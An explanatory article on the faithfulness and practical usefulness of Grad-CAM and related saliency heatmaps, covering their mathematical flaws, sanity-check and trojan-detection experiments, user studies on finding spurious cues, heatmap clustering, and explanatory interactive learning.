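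The test may explain some of the weakness. Covering most patches of a photograph barely changes the score, so ranking those patches by the change is largely noise. Grad-CAM's ReLU also sets many cells to exactly zero, so those cells can't be ranked against each other. On a network that answers questions about pictures, the correlation was much higher, at 0.60, against 0.42 for guided backpropagation. The heatmaps for that task correlated at only 0.136 with maps of where people looked to answer the questions.

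### How averaging can mislead

A network can treat the same pattern as evidence for a class in one place and against it in another. VGG can do this because it weights each cell separately. Suppose that one feature map responds to brown fur and finds it at the top left and the bottom right of a photograph. In the training data, fur at the bottom right usually belonged to a dog, so the network counts it against "horse". The feature map and the gradients of the horse score are

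$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by it:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap has two equally hot spots. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient gives a different result:

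$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here ⊙ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. If one linear layer without a constant term computes the score, the horse score is 6 − 2 = 4, and removing the fur at the bottom right would raise it to 6. Grad-CAM marks that fur as supporting "horse" as strongly as the fur at the top left. The ReLU doesn't correct the error because averaging has already removed the minus sign.

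Draelos and Carin describe the general problem. Within one feature map, Grad-CAM can keep the pattern of values or reverse all the signs together, but it can't rescale or reverse individual cells. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and adds up the cell-by-cell products:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

For a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, they prove that this map is exact at the last convolutional layer. The class score of such a network is

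$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^{ck}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

where $w^{ck}_{ij}$ is the weight of one cell and $b^c$ is a constant. The gradient at each cell equals its weight, so each cell of HiResCAM contains exactly what that position added to the score. Together, the cells add up to the score minus the constant.

HiResCAM produces the same heatmap as Grad-CAM and CAM if global average pooling comes before the linear layer, because averaging equal gradients doesn't change them. If a network has several fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to show what the network used.

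| End of the network | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | HiResCAM at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, then one linear layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact up to a constant factor, before the ReLU | Same map |
| One linear layer without pooling | Can mark cells that lowered the score | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM therefore makes no difference at the last layer of a standard ResNet. Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling to compare the two methods.

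On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, the mean distance between Grad-CAM's heatmaps and the true contributions of the cells ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM, the distance was necessarily zero, because HiResCAM computes those contributions. The experiment shows that averaging the gradients changes the heatmap in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

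Grad-CAM's heatmaps nevertheless overlapped the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's, with an average intersection over union of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of heatmaps judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger and more focused on the object for most classes, so someone choosing between the methods by eye would probably have picked Grad-CAM, even though it is less faithful. For sofas, the workers called Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of their answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

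Averaging can also make a sound network look faulty. Draelos and Carin applied both methods to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In two examples of lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might reject the network, or try to correct a fault it doesn't have.

### From cells to pixels

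Even an exact map of the last layer doesn't show which pixels mattered. Its cells contain the results of many earlier layers, and each layer gathers information from neighbouring positions. The part of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field. Its width in pixels is

$$r = 1 + \sum_l (f_l - 1)\, s_l$$

where $f_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_l$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of that layer's input. In VGG-16, 13 convolutional layers with filters of width 3 and four pooling layers with windows of width 2 lead up to the last set of feature maps. The sum gives a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels, in an image of 224 by 224.

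Software displays each cell as a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, but a cell near the middle of the grid can draw on about three quarters of the image, and a corner cell on a little over a fifth. Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge, because more paths through the filters connect them to the cell. This is why heatmaps often look well placed. But a source tag in the bottom-left corner can still contribute to a hot cell in the middle of the horse.

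HiResCAM has the same limitation. Its proof covers how the cells produce the score, and leaves open how the pixels produce the cells.

### Heat where the network has no input

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use one part of the image. They took a version of VGG-16 with a 14 by 14 grid, set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer, and kept them at zero while training the network on ImageNet. It learned to classify photographs well, with the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images.

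Cutting nine of the 14 rows leaves only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, with no path to the output. The remaining five rows correspond to the top 80 pixels, but their receptive fields extend down to pixel 170.

To test the heatmaps, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made images with two objects of the same class, one in the upper part and one in the lower part, which has no path to the output. They made one set by combining ImageNet photographs and another with image generators. A faithful heatmap would leave the lower object blank, but Grad-CAM and most of the related methods highlighted it too.

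This again happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. A feature map for dog faces responds to both dogs, since the convolutional layers process the whole image. The gradients are zero in the bottom nine rows, but Grad-CAM averages them with the gradients from the top five and applies the resulting weight to the whole map. The zeros only reduce the weight to about 36% of the average over the top rows, and rescaling removes that difference from the overlay.

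Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also use one weight per feature map. HiResCAM doesn't, and its map is zero in all nine disconnected rows. On this network, however, its map would also be blank between pixels 80 and 170, even though those pixels can affect the output through the receptive fields of the cells above. So a map that is exact for the cells can still be blank over pixels that the network used.

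Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer, one pooling layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid, and its other weights are random. If it has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell is positive wherever the image patch under it is not completely black, and their lower bound on that value is the same in both halves of the grid. The expected value is positive because the weighted sum at each cell is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, so the evidence for those comes from the experiment.

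A disconnected region like this can't occur at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, because pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same weight. The experiment applies mainly to networks that treat positions differently. Few of them will ignore a region completely, but a milder form of the same error can occur whenever the layers above use one part of a feature map more than another.

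### Randomising the network

Faithfulness is hard to measure, but any explanation of a network should at least meet the weaker requirement that a different network produces a different heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until none of the trained weights remained. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can do no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, and both tests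 on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its heatmaps changed as the weights became random and broke up into disconnected pieces when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their pictures stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. If a random network gives the same picture as a trained one, the picture cannot show what the trained network learned.

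Adebayo and colleagues found that such pictures looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may take it as evidence that the network used the bird, but any method that draws edges would have produced the same outline.

The failure of Guided Grad-CAM also casts doubt on the covering test described above, where Selvaraju and colleagues found that it had the highest correlation of all the methods they compared, 0.261. In ordinary photographs, an object's edges often coincide with the patches that matter to a network, so a method can do comparatively well on the test while depending very little on the network.

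Grad-CAM passed, with one exception. Adebayo and colleagues' measures included the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two pictures. On Inception v3, this index stayed as high for Grad-CAM as for the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so any two of them share much of their local structure.

The test results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test with images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the object that the trained network relied on and produced a different map for a random network. The paper concludes that the original tests gave no good reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. When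 a photograph contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, so the test can't show whether the maps are similar because of the method or the image.

Sensitivity to a network's weights is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM meets it, but still highlighted objects that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had disconnected from the output.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

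In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some widely used explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about a model. These include whether the output would rise or fall if a given input feature changed, and whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the input features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if its explanation of the sum of two models equals the sum of its explanations of each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods for dividing a model's output among its inputs, have both properties.

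Grad-CAM has neither, so the theorems don't cover it. In the earlier example with the horse's head and the cart wheel, the heatmap's values added up to 2 but the score was 1, because the ReLU had removed the negative part. The ReLU also breaks linearity. If a cell has the value −1 for one model and 2 for another with the same feature maps, the separate heatmaps show 0 and 2, but the heatmap for the sum of the models shows 1 instead of 2.

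The theorems leave open whether methods outside their scope do any better, so this does not count in Grad-CAM's favour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what question to answer, then running the model repeatedly on inputs changed to answer it. Pasting a source tag onto a photograph of a car is one such experiment.

### A cat with almost no probability

VGG-16 classified an altered photograph of a cat and a dog as "airliner", but Grad-CAM still located both animals. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness.

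The numbers show how this is possible. The probability of "tiger cat" had fallen to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between class scores, and this one means that the airliner score exceeded the cat score by about 37:

$$y^{\text{airliner}} - y^{\text{cat}} = \ln\frac{0.9999}{6.5\times10^{-17}} \approx 37$$

Grad-CAM's heatmap for "tiger cat" uses only the gradient of the cat score, so the airliner score doesn't affect it. As long as some feature maps respond to the cat and contribute to its score, the heatmap will show the cat, even if another class scores much higher. Rescaling then gives the map its usual bright peak.

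This robustness is useful for finding cats, and it could help a researcher see that the network's convolutional layers still register the animal. But it is a warning for an expert who wants to know why the network gave its answer. The heatmap may be faithful to the cat score, but the network answered "airliner", and the map contains no trace of what produced that answer. To look for it, the expert would have to request the heatmap for "airliner", and even that might not help, because the changes to the photograph were too small for a person to see. A clinical display could at least prevent the misunderstanding by showing each class's probability next to its heatmap.

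The failures described so far can occur without bad intent, but people can also deliberately train a network to produce misleading Grad-CAM heatmaps, as researchers did in earlier work cited by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of faithfulness mostly change the image and run the network again. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a common version with two parts. The removal test starts from the original image and sets pixels to zero, hottest first. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an image of zeros and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful heatmap should make confidence rise quickly. The area under the confidence curve summarises each test, with a small area better for removal and a large one better for insertion.

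They applied these tests to six kinds of network, both convolutional networks and transformers, on images of breast ultrasounds, pets and flowers. They used Grad-CAM throughout but varied the training. Some networks were trained with a penalty based on accurate outlines of the objects, and others with a penalty based on rough regions suggested by CLIP. The area was 39% smaller for removal and 35.3% larger for insertion with the accurate outlines than with the CLIP regions. Networks trained without any penalty also did worse than those trained with the outlines.

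*CAMAL* suggests that Grad-CAM's faithfulness varies from one trained network to another, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that Grad-CAM will be faithful on another. For the networks trained with CLIP's regions, confidence fell only gradually as the hottest pixels were removed, which means the heatmaps had ranked much of the important evidence too low. The paper doesn't rank Grad-CAM against other heatmap methods.

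The size of the difference is harder to interpret because heatmaps that overlap the objects well have an advantage in this test. Deleting a whole object will lower the confidence of almost any network that uses part of it. The networks trained with outlines had heatmaps that overlapped the objects far more than those of the other networks.

In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) looked instead for a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the prediction. For each image, they trained a small network to produce a mask that keeps some pixels and removes the rest. The training rewarded small, compact masks that left the classifier's output and internal activations mostly unchanged. It also required the prediction to hold when random noise filled the removed area. For one photograph of a dog, a mask that kept about 5% of the pixels was enough, and the classifier's confidence rose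 from 0.26 to 0.53.

They compared their masks with Grad-CAM on a few images. A network had labelled one of these "window shade" with a confidence of 0.22, and Grad-CAM highlighted both the shade and a bird in front of it. A mask that kept the shade and removed the bird raised the confidence to 0.78. The bird was not needed for the prediction, and it may have lowered the confidence. If it did, Grad-CAM was wrong to highlight the bird, an error that averaging can cause.

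This is weak evidence against Grad-CAM in general. There are only a few examples, and Suhail and colleagues used different training settings for each image, so they could have adjusted the settings until a mask looked convincing. The two methods also measure different things. In a photograph of several zucchini, their mask kept only one, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.89. Grad-CAM highlighted two. One was enough for the prediction, but both may have raised the score, in which case Grad-CAM correctly showed what the network used.

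## Can people find a network's wrong reasons by looking at heatmaps?

Researchers have found shortcuts that networks rely on by looking at heatmaps. The best-known Grad-CAM case involves photographs of doctors and nurses. But heatmaps help much less when viewers don't know what to look for.

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test images.

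The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair. The errors were consistent with this, since the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The search results turned out to be skewed, with men in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. A rule based on gender alone would have been right for 85.5% of these images, but for only half of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job.

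The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set. In the paper's examples, the heatmaps now highlighted a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves. The researchers made this correction by changing the training data rather than editing the heatmaps, which changed as a result.

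This is good evidence that a heatmap can help someone find a network's shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the heatmap was necessary, because a list of the misclassified photographs would also have shown female doctors and male nurses. The heatmaps alone could not have identified gender as the shortcut, since a network that relied on age or glasses could also highlight faces. That required the errors and the image counts. The people looking at the heatmaps had also built the network and knew where its training images came from. The people who examined the heatmaps in the sugar-beet study by Schramowski and colleagues also knew their subject well.

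### What online workers could see

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested people who knew nothing about the networks. They asked 43 online workers which of two objects each picture explained. The workers were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM pictures and 53.33% of those made with deconvolution, a method similar to guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%. The workers therefore got some information about the class from Guided Grad-CAM, but they still chose the wrong object nearly four times in ten.

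Another experiment tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09% on PASCAL VOC 2007, and AlexNet had 69.20%. The researchers showed 54 workers an explanation from each network, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly so that the workers could not judge them by their predictions. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

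The workers preferred the more accurate network, but most of that preference appeared with guided backpropagation alone, whose pictures hardly change when a network's weights are random. The workers may therefore have been responding partly to differences in how edges appear in the two architectures' pictures. Comparing a good and a bad version of the same architecture would have ruled this out.

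Neither experiment used plain Grad-CAM heatmaps, and neither asked anyone to find a fault. They also provide little evidence about experts. Anyone can recognise a cat, but it takes training to know whether a bright patch on an X-ray is a plausible place for a disease. A radiologist might notice faults that an online worker would miss, or might think of a medical reason for a patch that is there by accident.

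### A planted background

To measure how well people find faults, researchers need networks whose faults they know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created one by pasting every bird in its training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

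They then applied 15 explanation methods, not including Grad-CAM, to the network. They compared each method's map with an ideal map that put all the importance on the background, using the structural similarity index, which gives identical pictures a score of 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, but did well against a second ideal map that allowed some parts of the background to matter more than others. The researchers concluded that the methods can reveal this fault.

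People made less use of the maps than one would expect from these scores. In a separate experiment, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and heatmaps from one of three gradient-based methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on backgrounds.

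With two of the three methods, participants were more sceptical of the faulty network, and most said that the heatmaps did not highlight what they had expected, though some still recommended it. They rejected a network trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but they based that judgement overwhelmingly on its predictions. A strange heatmap next to a correct label is harder to recognise as a fault than a wrong label is.

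This shortcut was also an easy one to see. It filled the whole background, and it was present in every training image.

### Not knowing what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task more realistic in a follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

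The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, which the network sorted by bone age, the cue appeared in images of children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of the images to the cue's class, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10% with every cue and class. This test needs no heatmap, but someone must already suspect the cue.

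They then compared saliency maps from faulty and sound networks, again using structural similarity. The four methods for making the maps were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. They treated similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The faulty network for hand X-rays produced maps of tagged images that resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81. Someone who suspected the tag could therefore have confirmed the suspicion by checking a tagged image. The scores were only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background, which people can see but which has no outline for a map to match.

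Maps from sound networks also marked the tag. On hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal map of the tag was 0.46 to 0.61, even though these networks barely responded to the tag. On dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.76 for a sound network and 0.71 for a faulty one. An expert could not have told from such a map which network needed correcting.

The engineer's main difficulty, however, is that the images she inspects may not contain the tag. To simulate this, the researchers compared maps from faulty and sound networks on untagged images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. They concluded that the methods would not alert her to an unknown tag. On their scale, 0.35 is a weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has no second network to compare hers with, and a difference on an untagged image wouldn't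 show her a tag.

In another experiment from the study, 200 participants rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some saw the results of TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

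| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the faulty network, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from this that such tools are unreliable in practice. The median ratings are slightly more favorable to heatmaps. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, with or without a warning, while people who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from installing the network.

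TCAV's advantage depends on the warning in another way, because its users have to choose which concepts to test. They can discover that a network relies on a hospital tag only if they have already thought of testing for tags.

The study did not test Grad-CAM, which might raise fewer false alarms because it depends more on the trained weights than guided backpropagation does. But Grad-CAM shares the main limitation that a user can see a tag only by choosing an image that contains it and requesting the heatmap for the class that the tag predicts.

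### Rare triggers

Choosing the right image by chance becomes less likely as the cue becomes rarer. If a share $p$ of the images contains the cue, the probability of seeing it at least once among $n$ random images is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a cue appears in one of every 3,000 images, someone who inspects 100 heatmaps has about a 3% chance of seeing an image that contains it. To have a 95% chance, they would have to inspect about 9,000.

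Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, showed that networks can learn cues that are rare in their training data. They altered about one in 3,000 training images of a ResNet-50 by inserting a small picture and changing the label. A smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph then made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a green star on a photograph of a wallet made it label the photograph "orangutan" 98.0% of the time. The network had 12 such faults, called trojans, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The picture that sets off a trojan is called its trigger.

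The researchers then removed the problem of finding the right image by giving 16 saliency methods photographs that contained a trigger. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the trigger's location and compared the results with those of an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods did modestly better than the detector on average.

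Guided Grad-CAM was one of the 16 methods tested, but Casper and colleagues don't list it among the six that did better than the edge detector. This fits its reliance on guided backpropagation, which produces pictures that resemble edge drawings. Casper and colleagues did not test plain Grad-CAM, which could do better because the triggers were large enough for a coarse heatmap to locate. Each trigger measured 64 by 64 pixels and would cover about 16 cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

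This benchmark is a fairer test of faithfulness than measuring overlap with an object, because the researchers knew that the trigger caused the output. But it gives a lower score to a map that marks only the part of the trigger the network needed. If the emoji's mouth were enough to make the network answer "bullfrog", a map of the mouth alone would be faithful but would correlate less well with the whole emoji.

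Casper and colleagues also question what saliency maps add when the user already has the right images. If a network labels a photograph of a wallet with a green star "orangutan", the user can suspect the star without a heatmap. This objection is weaker when the network relies on a source tag in a photograph of a horse, because the label is correct and the user has no error to investigate.

A user who has no images containing the trigger can still look for it with feature synthesis, which constructs pictures that produce a chosen output. But people often can't recognise what these pictures show. Casper and colleagues showed such pictures to 1,000 people and asked them to identify each trigger from eight options. Even with the best individual methods, participants were right less than 50% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

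### Sorting heatmaps into groups

A person can't study a heatmap for every image in a dataset. In their work on the horse photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few from each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that this is needed because heatmaps of individual predictions can't establish that a network consistently avoids shortcuts.

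SpRAy begins with heatmaps for all images of interest, such as every photograph labelled "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP for this, not Grad-CAM. They shrank each heatmap to a coarser grid by adding up neighbouring values. The next step measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is, usually with a Gaussian kernel:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

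Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two heatmaps written as lists of numbers, and $\sigma$ controls how fast the similarity falls as the distance between them grows. Suppose each heatmap has four cells, listed as top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. The heatmaps for two photographs highlight a horse at the top left, with values (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The heatmap for a third highlights a source tag at the bottom left, with values (0, 0, 1, 0). If $2\sigma^2 = 1$, the similarity of the first two is $e^{-0.02} \approx 0.98$, and the similarity of the first and third is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$.

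These numbers define a graph in which every heatmap is a point and every similarity is the strength of a link. Spectral clustering divides the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It uses the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

$$L = D - S$$

where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each row of $S$. If the graph consists of several groups with no links between them, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. When the links between groups are weak but not absent, a few eigenvalues lie close to zero and the next one is clearly larger. The position of this gap suggests how many groups there are.

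A person then looks at images from each group. If one group has photographs with all their heat in the bottom-left corner, the source tag becomes obvious, even if only a small share of the images carry it. The person no longer has to know what to look for in advance, but still has to recognise the problem when looking at the group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to a network that played the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball. Grouping the heatmaps separated phases of play that the researchers had already identified by hand. Grouping the game images showed these phases less clearly, so the heatmaps revealed more about the network's strategy than the images alone did.

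With hundreds of classes, even inspecting the groups takes a long time, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how cleanly each class's heatmaps separate into groups. A person can then start with the most suspicious classes. Heatmaps can also separate cleanly when the network's reasons are sound. For example, close-ups of horses' heads and photographs of distant horses could form separate groups even though the network uses the animal in both.

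SpRAy can't find a shortcut that is absent from the dataset. It may also miss one that appears in every image of a class, because no second group would stand out. If all the horse photographs carried the tag in the same corner, the analysis might return a single group, and a person would still have to examine it and notice the corner.

A shortcut that moves around, like the emoji in the trojan experiment, might also not form a group, because the kernel compares heatmaps cell by cell. It treats heat on a tag in the left corner as entirely different from heat on the same tag in the right corner.

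Some shortcuts are also in the same part of the image as the proper evidence. The 2026 reproducibility study uses handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and the rest are white. LRP can assign separate values to the red, green and blue parts of a pixel, so its heatmaps could differ between the two kinds of zero. Grad-CAM has only one value per cell, so it could produce the same heatmap whether a network uses the colour or the shape. The same problem arises with the doctors and nurses, since heat on a man's face and heat on a woman's face would fall into one group.

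Automatic grouping of image parts has similar gaps. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) examined ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and groups the segments into concepts. People can't inspect the hospital tag as a concept unless the cutting step isolates it in its own segment. That step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### When a vision-language model does the looking

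Another way to cover a whole dataset is to have a vision-language model examine the heatmaps. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, built a system that does this with Grad-CAM. A coloured overlay can obscure the details of a picture, so they used the heatmap to black out everything outside the hot regions. If $v_{xy}$ is the heatmap's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, the pixel's brightness is multiplied by

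$$M_{xy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(\beta - v_{xy})}}$$

With $\alpha = 25$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a pixel with a value of 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness and a pixel with a value of 0.3 keeps 8%. The vision-language model receives the darkened picture and the network's predicted label, and rates from 0 to 5 how well the visible region supports the label. A low rating for a correct label suggests that the network chose the label for the wrong reasons.

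To check the ratings, the researchers scored 200 images themselves. Their scores correlated at 0.54 with GPT-4o-mini's, 0.50 with Gemini 1.5 Flash's, and 0.71 with one another's. Raising $\beta$ to 0.6 increased the correlation with Gemini's scores to 0.64. The models therefore came fairly close to human agreement, although the only human raters were the researchers who had designed the system.

The researchers also tested whether the system could detect a planted shortcut. They trained 31 networks to distinguish cats from dogs, some on ordinary photographs and others on a set in which every cat photograph had a red dot at the top right. For each network, they took 20 training images and counted how many had a wrong label or a low rating. Networks trained with the dot tended to have more such images, and the correlation between this count and the type of training had a magnitude of 0.70.

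Unlike the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues and by Casper and colleagues, this one used Grad-CAM itself, and the system needed no information about the dot. But the conditions were favourable, because the images came from the training set, so the cat photographs among them contained the dot, always in the same corner. A correlation of 0.70 also accounts for only about half of the variation between networks, so the count would probably be misleading for some of them.

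Nguyen and colleagues used small models, and newer ones may read the pictures more accurately. A more accurate model would still rate how well the visible region fits the label, which is a form of overlap with the expert. It might well give a high rating to a darkened photograph that shows only a woman's face and is labeled "nurse".

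## How is an expert's correction fed back into training?

Fixing a problem that a heatmap reveals requires further training. Developers improved the network that sorted doctors from nurses by adding photographs of female doctors and male nurses, but a hospital may have no more scans of a rare disease to add. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) instead uses the expert's objection to the heatmap, which software turns into altered copies of the training images or an extra term in the training loss.

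### The interactive loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, first set out XIL as an extension of active learning, in which a program chooses unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. XIL also shows the person the model's prediction and an explanation of it. With a network and heatmaps, one round has five steps:

1. The software selects an image.
2. The network predicts a label.
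3. An explanation method, such as Grad-CAM, produces a heatmap for that label.
4. The expert looks at the image, the label and the heatmap, and corrects what is wrong.
5. The software adds the image and the correction to the training data and retrains the network.

The rounds continue until the network is good enough or the budget for the expert's time runs out.

Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases. If the label and the explanation are both right, the expert does nothing. If the label is wrong, the expert supplies the correct one and doesn't have to comment on the explanation. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the expert marks the parts that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

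They also state that the explanation of a wrong label is necessarily wrong, but a network can rely on the right lesion and still give it the wrong name. Their mistake does little harm here because the expert corrects only the label in such cases.

Choosing which images to show the expert is hard. Active learning usually picks examples the network is uncertain about, because their labels are the most informative. But a network that relies on a source tag may be very confident about every photograph with the tag, so this rule would rarely show the expert the cases XIL was designed for. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six XIL methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* and selected images at random for all of them.

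In experiments, there is often only one round of correction. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network on images of sugar beet leaves and showed its heatmaps to a plant physiologist. The leaves lay on agar, a nutrient jelly, and the network had used the agar to recognise infected samples. She decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers applied this rule to every training image by masking everything except the leaf. This replaced thousands of individual corrections, but it works only when a single rule fits all the images.

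### Counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, turns corrections into counterexamples, which are copies of a training image with the marked region altered and the label kept. The software can fill the region with random values, a chosen value, or the content of the same region in another image of the same class. It makes a fixed number of copies for each marked region, so at five copies per region, an expert who marks two regions adds ten images to the training set.

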